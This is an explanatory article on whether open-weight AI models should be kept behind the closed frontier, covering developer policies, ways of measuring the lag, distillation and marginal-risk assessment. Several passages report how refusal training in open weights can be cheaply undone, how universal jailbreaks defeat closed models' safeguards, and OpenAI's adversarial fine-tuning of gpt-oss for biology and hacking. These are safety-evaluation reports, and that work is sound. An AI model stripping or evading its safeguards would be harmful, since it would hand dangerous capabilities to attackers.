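# Should open-weight AI models be kept behind the closed frontier?

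## What keeping open-weight models behind the frontier means, and which developers do it

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the model's abilities depend on them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind it. A closed model stays on its developer's or a licensed host's machines, and outsiders can only send it requests and read the replies. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. DeepSeek's models and Meta's older Llama models are open-weight.

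The frontier consists of the strongest publicly available closed models. Open-weight models have trailed it by about four months on average, according to a 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Some developers and governments want to maintain a gap deliberately. Under this behind-the-frontier rule, they accept a release of weights only when a stronger model, or class of models, already exists. Supporters sometimes interpret the rule differently, so a release that satisfies one can alarm another.

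### What changes when anyone can download the weights

To stop misuse, the provider of a closed model can filter requests, block some replies, watch accounts for suspicious patterns and cut customers off. It can do none of this to a copy running on someone else's computer. Withers (2024) described the problem to the US Commerce Department in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written on behalf of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Someone who holds the weights can generally remove such safeguards easily. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that training mostly leaves the underlying ability in place, and a user can reverse it cheaply with fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

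Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If a researcher discovers a dangerous capability months after release, the developer of a closed model can patch it or switch it off the same day, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning but cannot change or disable the copies people already have.

Meta's most recent large release, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion parameters, and *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two well-equipped Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training because people may run it without a filter. Meta also recommends that people who deploy the model add their own guardrails, but it can't make them do so.

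In July 2026, a group of technology companies published a joint statement urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks": the original developer loses control, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders need models of comparable strength because attackers already use advanced AI, and that relying on a few closed models creates its own single points of failure.

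In return for the loss of control, open weights let researchers study the model itself instead of guessing at it from its replies. Withers warns that this inspection is less useful than it is for software, because people can't read the insides of a neural network the way they read code. Developers can also adapt the model to their own work. By August 2025 they had shared more than 38,000 derivatives of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). A hospital or a law firm can run the model on its own hardware, so no outside company sees its data. Vendors also find it harder to overcharge or abandon customers who can host a model themselves.

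Some uses would hardly exist without open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on their phones.

Open-weight models are often loosely called "open source". Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences can also be restrictive. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the licence for Muse Spark Open requires a separate agreement from companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month. None of this affects the safety question much, since a criminal who has the model's weights is unlikely to follow the licence.

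### Four versions of the rule

The versions differ in what a release has to trail.

- Own-best: the developer must already have a stronger model of its own.
- Best-closed: some developer, anywhere, must already offer a stronger closed model.
- Best-open: an equal or stronger open-weight model must already be available for download.
- Danger threshold: the release must fall below a fixed level of dangerous capability, whatever other models exist.

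Own-best protects a product and gives the developer some experience with a more capable system before it releases a weaker one. Best-closed is meant to provide adaptation time, the period in which society can prepare for a capability before it becomes freely available. Best-open rests on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If an equally strong model is already freely available, releasing another should add little danger. A danger threshold doesn't depend on comparisons with other models, but somebody has to decide where to set it and build a test that can tell which side a model falls on.

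In an invented case, a small company called Reedbed wants to publish the weights of its best model, Heron. Heron scores 60 on a test of general ability and 30 on a separate test of how much it helps with cyberattacks.

| Version of the rule | What Heron faces | Does Heron pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Own-best | Reedbed's next-best model scores 48 | No |
| Best-closed | The best closed model anywhere scores 75 | Yes |
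| Best-open | The best downloadable model scores 55 | No |
| Danger threshold | The limit on the cyberattack test is 40 | Yes |

If a larger company whose closed model scores 75 bought Heron, Heron would then pass own-best. If a rival also published weights that score 62, Heron would pass best-open as well. It would still be the same file, and a criminal could do the same things with it. If instead a more skilled tester got a score of 45 from Heron on the cyberattack test, Heron would fail the danger threshold but still pass best-closed, because no model's general score would have changed. Own-best, best-closed and best-open all compare ranks, using rank as a stand-in for danger.

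Keeping open models behind the frontier may be a decent stand-in for keeping them below a danger threshold. The AI Frontiers commentary opposes the rule but fairly explains why people support it: developers and regulators increasingly understand the risks of models behind the frontier, while a model at the frontier may have a risk profile nobody has seen before. The commentary argues that open release should be the default, with restrictions only where the evidence of harm is strong. Part of its case, made in August 2025, was that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage, a claim that has held up poorly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's closed model Astra had crossed the "Critical" line in its safety framework. OpenAI defines this as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how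 to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. That line is a danger threshold in the sense above, because it depends on what a model can do and not on how it ranks against other models.

Withers suggested a variant in which the United States, as long as it led, might encourage the spread of American models "near or slightly ahead of Chinese equivalents" and discourage the spread of the most advanced ones. Foreign developers might then come to depend on American models instead of building their own. A model released under that policy would trail the American frontier but could still be the strongest open-weight model in the world, which best-open forbids.

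### Developers that hold their best models back

An open model can trail the frontier because its developer has a better model and withholds the weights, which is a policy, or simply because the developer has nothing better to release. The easiest way to tell which is the case is to check what other models the company has.

OpenAI first tried a cautious release with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only a much smaller version, citing the risk that people would use the full one to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In this staged release, the early versions lagged behind the full GPT-2 rather than a separate, stronger model, and the delay gave OpenAI time to look for misuse.

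OpenAI then published no open language model for about five years. When it released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its reasoning had changed. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind the closed frontier, including OpenAI's own GPT-5. GPT-5 came out two days after gpt-oss. The open models were therefore behind OpenAI's best model when they were released, but the public had not yet used that model and had little time to adapt to its capabilities.

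OpenAI's position is now mixed. It keeps its frontier models closed. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company was missing from the July 2026 statement when it first appeared, but OpenAI later signed, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that he feared a future in which a few companies, models or people control AI. He added that fear of AI escaping human control could bring this about by persuading people to trade freedom for safety. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the remarks in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：担心人工智能会被少数强势主体掌控* (2026), which named the two gpt-oss models from the year before as the company's open releases.

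Developers also have a financial motive for keeping open-weight models behind the frontier. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public, at valuations that depend on charging high prices for access to closed models. A free model of nearly equal strength undercuts those prices. Because safety and revenue are both reasons for the same policy, an outsider can't easily tell from the policy which one motivates a developer.

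Meta has changed its position the most. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long argument for open models alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest version performed nearly as well as the closed models of the time. He argued that developers need models they control, that wide scrutiny makes systems safer, and that Meta could release models openly because its business does not depend on selling access to them. A year later he wrote that more powerful systems would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta also delayed its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth.

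By October 2026 this caution had become stated policy at Meta. On the 12th Meta launched Muse Wonder, a closed model. On the 15th it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that for both safety and capability reasons "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, contrasted this with Zuckerberg's remark five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. The remark and the policy may be consistent, because Zuckerberg could have been objecting to models that nobody outside the company can use, and Meta has launched Muse Wonder, though only in closed form.

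Muse Spark Open is two versions behind Meta's latest model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, identifies it as the August model with added safety training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Muse Spark 1.3 was out by 2 September, when Meta would not say whether it would open the weights. Muse Wonder followed. The open version arrived about two months after the closed one, and according to Lambert, the safety training lowered its score by one point on a widely used composite index.

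The distance to Muse Wonder is much larger, though harder to pin down, because Meta launched that model without benchmark results. Lambert places it about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, Astra can serve as a rough substitute, and Amazon has since tested Astra and Muse Spark Open side by side. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Astra scored 71.2 and Muse Spark Open 56.6. On Terminal-Bench Science, which sets scientific tasks, the scores were 67.9 and 1.0. (Amazon ran those tests itself and was launching a competitor at the time.)

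Muse Spark Open passes all four versions of the rule, but few large releases would be an easier test. Meta has better models, other companies have better closed models, and Lambert ranks it below two Chinese open-weight models that were already available, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Meta also reports that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own framework on severe risks.

Google has practised own-best since February 2024, with less argument. Its Gemma models are open-weight, mostly small enough to run on a single machine, and built from the same research as Gemini, its closed commercial line. Google joined the July statement within two days. Elon Musk's xAI promised own-best explicitly. Musk said in 2025 that the company would open each generation of its Grok models once the next was fully out. xAI published Grok 2.5 that August, when Grok 4 was already on sale, and Musk promised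 to open Grok 3 in about six months.

Anthropic sells only closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he saw benefits in smaller open models but thought the continued scaling of open models was heading down a dangerous path. In a 2025 podcast interview, he called the open-or-closed question a "red herring". He argued that publishing weights does not let people read a model the way they can read source code, that someone still has to pay to run it, and that he judges a competitor's model by how good it is. In August 2026, IT之家 described Anthropic as the only large AI company that had not signed the July statement. It also quoted a June essay in which Amodei called Anthropic's Mythos model a very real threat to cybersecurity, finance and critical infrastructure. A developer that believes this about a model has a reason to withhold its weights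 regardless of how the model ranks against others.

### Developers that publish the best they have

Mistral shows how money can determine whether a developer keeps its best model closed. It built its reputation on open weights, but in February 2024 it kept its new flagship, Mistral Large, closed. Withers recounts that its chief executive asked on social media for "a little patience", explaining that the company could do only so much with 1,500 Nvidia chips. Mistral defends openness largely as a way for European governments and firms to run capable AI on their own machines without depending on American providers. It signed the July 2026 statement on the first day. In October it announced Mistral Large 4 before the weights were ready, and by 1 December Amazon was listing it as an open-weight model.

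The leading Chinese labs have generally published their flagships, so they fail own-best. They trail the American frontier because they have not managed to catch up. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, warned a Beijing conference in January 2026 against reading too much into China's open releases, and said the gap with the United States might be widening. Among open-weight models, China leads the United States. Lambert counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that beat every Western one except Muse Spark Open and Beam, which is from the American start-up Reflection.

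DeepSeek and Moonshot have given reasons for openness that have little to do with safety. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that a closed model gives only a short-lived advantage in such a fast-moving field, and that a company's lasting strength is its people, whom open work helps to attract. When Moonshot opened Kimi K2 in 2025, one of its engineers cited reputation and outside contributions as reasons, and added that publishing weights forces a team to meet higher technical standards because outsiders can check the result. Moonshot has also had to defend how it got so close to the frontier. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, American officials accused some Chinese teams of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive quoted by 吕, credited K3's gains to original work on its architecture.

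The Chinese government has encouraged this. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. A safety framework issued the following month under the country's internet regulator listed dangers of open models, including flaws that spread to everything built on them and easier misuse by criminals. Neither document makes a release conditional on a stronger model already existing. Chinese companies also use openness as a selling point abroad. In October 2026, Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. Mistral makes a similar argument for its own models.

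Amazon is the latest developer to join this group. IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) noted that Amazon had not signed the July statement two days after its publication, and suggested Amazon's large stake in Anthropic as the explanation. On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for coding and office work. Amazon (2026) says it did so because customers want to run a model on their own hardware and customize it with their own data.

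Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", but its own benchmark table supports that only if "frontier" means the best open models. The table compares Ergo with three of the newest closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on twelve benchmarks. Ergo trails all three on eight of them, sometimes by a wide margin. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, for example, it scored 20.5, while the lowest-scoring of the three scored 44.9. On the other four benchmarks, Ergo beats one or two of the three. It also beats two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on most of the tests.

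Ergo therefore passes the best-closed test on nearly any reading. It is doubtful that it passes the own-best test, since Amazon's comparison includes no stronger Amazon model. Whether it passes the best-open test depends on which benchmarks are counted. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Amazon lists as open-weight, beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks, while Ergo wins on all three that Amazon built. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, higher than any closed model in the table.

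## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

With results as mixed as Ergo's, nobody can say how far behind a model is without first choosing a score. After that the procedure is short. Take the best open-weight model available on a given date, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the days since that closed model came out. In symbols:

L(t) = t − F(O(t))

Here t is the date, O(t) is the best open-weight score available by then, and F(s) is the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored s or more. L is the lag. The score gap, G, is the distance in points between the best closed score, C, and the best open one on the same day:

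G(t) = C(t) − O(t)

Lags are easier to compare across tests than score gaps because they are all measured in days, while the size of a score gap depends heavily on the test. In an early comparison, Epoch AI found OpenAI's o1 ahead of Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 29 on hard competition mathematics.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied the procedure to an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had arrived and F(O(t)) stayed at 1 September while t moved on. The lag will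 grow by a day every day until an open-weight model beats 337, and then it will drop all at once. The score gap stays flat between releases and jumps when a closed developer releases a stronger model. On 3 December it was 31 points, because Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

Both numbers for Kimi are correct. Moonshot took 64 days to catch up with a particular level, and the best capability that anyone could download on 3 December was 93 days old. An average over every day will therefore be longer than an average over release days. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December, but it did not affect the overall lag because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it.

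### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI has published three overall estimates of the lag since 2024. TIME reported the first in November of that year, when Ben Cottier, who led the work, put the lag at about one year. The later two use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Published | Period covered | Lag | Score gap |
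|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Models released since 2018 | About 12 months | None given on this scale |
| October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | 7 ECI points (0 to 14) |
| May 2026 | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | 8 ECI points (7 to 11) |

Most of the apparent drop in the lag after 2024 must come from a difference in method, because the October 2025 estimate also covers 2023 and 2024.

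Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, shows how this happens. In its first report, Epoch AI found that the model matched the original GPT-4 after about 16 months. In its second analysis, Epoch put the lag at about 14 months and credited a different open model, DeepSeek-V2, with catching up. The second analysis also covers levels above GPT-4, but closed models had gained only four points on the index in fifteen months. GPT-4 scored 126, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama 3.1 came out, scored 130. An open model that reached GPT-4's level was therefore almost at the frontier, and Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Raschka's index, the same model was 71 days behind at release, counting from the launch of GPT-4o.

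One model was 16 months behind closed models, 71 days behind or roughly level with them, depending on the question the analyst asked. The gap also varies by task, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the range in Epoch's 2024 report as 5 to 22 months.

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a generous standard, and when Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Epoch also starts counting later than Raschka does, from the last day the closed frontier was still at the open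 model's level rather than the day a closed model first reached it.

Dividing the May score gap by the May lag (8 points ÷ 4 months) implies that closed models gain about two ECI points a month. The closed frontier actually gained about one point a month, rising from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.2 with GPT-5.5 the following April. The mismatch arises largely because Epoch ignores small deficits when it measures the lag but counts them in full when it measures the score gap. The stricter six-month lag implies 1.3 points a month. The frontier's measured pace is therefore a better basis for converting points into months than the ratio of the two headline numbers.

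Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This gap differs from the one between open and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and Llama was both American and open.

### Why other tests give longer lags

The largest known source of disagreement is whether the test questions are public. Across 17 benchmarks with enough results to compare, open models in 2026 trailed by roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by failing to filter them out of the training data, and they can build practice tasks that closely resemble a known test. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this than closed developers, and warns that its four-month figure may be too low as a result.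 Private tests have a bias in the other direction, because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to its developer's servers, which partly exposes them to that developer.

People who use the models every day tend to favor the longer estimates of the gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) built their own composite of coding, research and office benchmarks for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher on it than Claude Fable 5, but that they still preferred Fable for their own work. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open models can look strong while lacking some of closed models' ability to generalize, a quality the industry calls "big model smell". Benchmarks can overstate how useful closed models are, too. Interconnects pointed to Google's Gemini 3, which had superb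 benchmark results but hardly featured in the agent tools people were using.

The lag matters most for safety in hacking, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, each needing a specific skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. AISI's internal tests through most of 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months.

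Epoch AI's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which, Epoch says, measure how well a model can turn a security flaw into a working attack. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 the best open model on the index was GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by less on cyber than it did overall. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with a four-month-old closed model on cyber and a six-month-old one overall. Lags of six or seven months also appear outside cyber. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at working out from photographs how IKEA furniture fits together.

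A lag can also hide a large difference in what models can do today. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

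The formula covers only levels that open models have already reached, so it can't show how long open developers will need to match a sudden leap by closed models. AISI acknowledged this limit in its own estimate. It said that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and that its results did not predict whether open models would follow.

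Limited testing makes open models look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. It also ran them through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to score OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and noted that its estimate of the current gap was probably too large.

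Counting unreleased models would make the gap larger. The lag is measured from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had the model for months by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic held its Mythos model for about 114 days before releasing Fable. Adding 114 days would nearly double a four-month lag. The lag from public release is the right figure for a rule about public models, but it understates how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

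### How Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 narrowed the gap

Meta caught up in 2024 mainly by spending heavily on compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, nearly twice its estimate for GPT-4. It also helped that OpenAI's GPT-4 models were improving slowly. Cloutier and colleagues argue that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, while focusing its research on a different kind of model.

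That model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, seven weeks after Llama 3.1. It was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It did far better than earlier models at mathematics and code, which immediately reopened the gap between open and closed models.

DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. It built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, a general model it had already trained. The model attempted many problems whose answers a program could check, trying each one many times, and training made the successful lines of reasoning more likely. DeepSeek had reduced the computation this takes with a method called GRPO. The usual approach trains a second large model to estimate how well an attempt is going, while GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same problem.

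Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of its figure for o1, which it describes as speculative. It adds that many claims about how little R1 cost are overstated. Share prices of AI companies fell sharply on the news of R1 but soon recovered. The effect on other developers lasted longer. Several Chinese laboratories began publishing weights, and Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. However, Cloutier and colleagues say that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work.

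DeepSeek's R1, released 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, matched it at release on Raschka's index but was still 12.1 points short on the SemiAnalysis composite. On that composite, DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. By then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had moved the frontier on again.

Whether the lag has grown or shrunk since R1 depends on the measure. Using another Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows that the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3, a few weeks before R1, and then fell to between two and three and a half months. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was smallest around R1 and has grown ever since, on both public and private tests. The falling trend is somewhat suspect because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in that index between versions, which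 is why Raschka used a different index.

Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap as moving in cycles. A closed laboratory finds a new way to make models useful and jumps ahead, then the others work out how it was done. They count three eras and say that open models took half as long to catch up in each one as in the one before. The cycle fits the record well, but the halving is less certain because it rests on three eras and depends on which closed model the count starts from. For the latest era, the catch-up time is 4.8 months counting from Claude Opus 4.5 and six months counting from GPT-5.2.

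### Does distillation fix the distance?

Distillation could explain why open models keep trailing closed ones. A developer can't train on a closed model's answers until that model is available. If open developers depend on those answers, their models should trail by a steady margin and never overtake the closed ones.

Some copying probably does happen. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) this way, and about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs to improve Kimi K3, which Moonshot disputes. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Kimi K3 was out by 20 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs to refine K3 in those six weeks, but it would hardly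 have had time to build the model from them.

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can pass on much of the stronger model's ability. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test, against 79.8% for R1, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%. Epoch thinks, in what it calls a weak judgement, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power. It doubts that distillation can replace the large-scale trial and error that reasoning models need.

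The data contradict the claim that open models trail closed ones by a "fixed distance". Raschka's figures for the lag at release range from 64 to 175 days, and Llama 3.1 briefly matched the frontier on Epoch's index. A closed teacher model also doesn't limit an open model's score on every test, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's DeepSWE result showed.

Abilities that closed developers block offer a better test. Anthropic's filters stop Claude from answering advanced hacking requests, so training data built from Claude's answers should contain few examples of them. The Decoder suggests that this is why Kimi K3 did well in general but badly at exploiting Chrome. That is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, such filters also slow the spread of dangerous skills. But GLM-5.2 did relatively better on cyber than overall in CAISI's tests, which is hard to reconcile with the theory unless Z.ai got the training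 data for those skills elsewhere. AISI and CAISI also switched off the American models' safeguards for the Chrome test, so they compared Kimi K3 with abilities that few customers could have used, let alone copied.

Epoch AI thinks computing power is the main cause of the lag. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a developer with less of it learns more slowly what works. Copying published ideas helps, but a developer that understood a new closed model on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the frontier would advance in the meantime. That alone could produce a lag of several months without any distillation.

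Talent probably widens the gap. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and the richer labs can hire people away. DeepSeek's methods show that a lab with a smaller budget can still do original work, and a shortage of chips is a strong reason to look for training methods that need less computing power. But Epoch expects the labs with the most computing power to make most of the big discoveries, because they can test more ideas at full scale.

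If Epoch is right, the lag should stay roughly the same as long as the ratio of computing budgets does, and grow if American data centres pull further ahead of what Chinese developers can buy, rent or smuggle. Closed developers could also lengthen the lag by selling their best models only to selected customers, which would leave open developers less to distil. Amazon does not fit the theory well, because it has far more computing power than Moonshot, yet its first Ergo release was 175 days behind the frontier, while Moonshot's most recent release had been 64 days behind.

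## Testing whether a trailing open model is safe to release

A model four months behind the frontier may still be dangerous to release. Its developer also has to ask what criminals could do with the weights that they can't do already, and whether defenders will be ready for it.

### The marginal-risk test

The usual method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. The assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

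1. Name the threat: who would do it, with what resources, and how the model would help them.
2. Establish what those people can already do with search engines, ordinary software and other existing tools.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters, software updates and laws.
4. Estimate how much danger the release adds to that starting point.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added danger, including by using the model themselves.
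6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little danger in the search for software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for that, defenders could use the same tools on their own code, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. But they thought open models did add to the danger of fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no skill make them of a chosen person, sometimes on a phone. The team also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them.

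Their answer on software flaws depended on three stated assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The assumptions about access and balance look much weaker in late 2026, so that answer needs redoing. The method's inventors also acknowledge that it doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its dangers and can't identify dangers nobody has thought of.

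The result of the test depends heavily on what the assessor counts as already available. If closed models count, almost any trailing model seems to add little risk. But a closed provider can refuse a request or ban a customer, so a criminal may not have access to everything a closed model can do. Those controls don't always work, though. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in two closed models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

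### Ergo and the stronger model already available

The argument is strongest for Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. By then, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher overall score, had been available to download for 27 days, so holding Ergo back would not have delayed public access to a model that scores at least as high.

An overall score can hide a lead in one field, however. The table combines Raschka's overall scores with results that Amazon published.

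| Measure | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 323 | 337 |
| FrontierSWE v2, a public coding benchmark | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| Amazon's software engineering test | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| Amazon's test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 |
| Amazon's code quality test | 32.1 | 28.1 |

These leads are in ordinary software work. None of the twelve benchmarks in Amazon's comparison is devoted to hacking or biological weapons, so they can't show whether Ergo adds anything in those fields. Somebody would have to test both models there to find out.

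GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into attacks. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to work on safety. A comparison of overall scores would have missed the CyberGym lead. Even Epoch AI's cyber index, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, hides that lead by averaging it with other results.

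A lower price can also make a model more dangerous. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even a criminal who learns nothing new from the cheaper model could use it to attack about 45 times as many targets for the same money. Ergo costs only about 10% less per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's software test, which is too small a difference to change the assessment.

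### How OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested their models

Many developers assess an open-weight release by counting how often the model refuses harmful requests. This tests only the published model, which an attacker can retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI simulated such an attack before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed the attacker was a skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, able to retrain a model but not to build one like gpt-oss from scratch. The company removed the larger gpt-oss model's refusals, with almost no loss of ability, and then trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking.

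OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger precautions. On four internal biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3 at hacking.

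According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They also didn't give the rival open models this extra training, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

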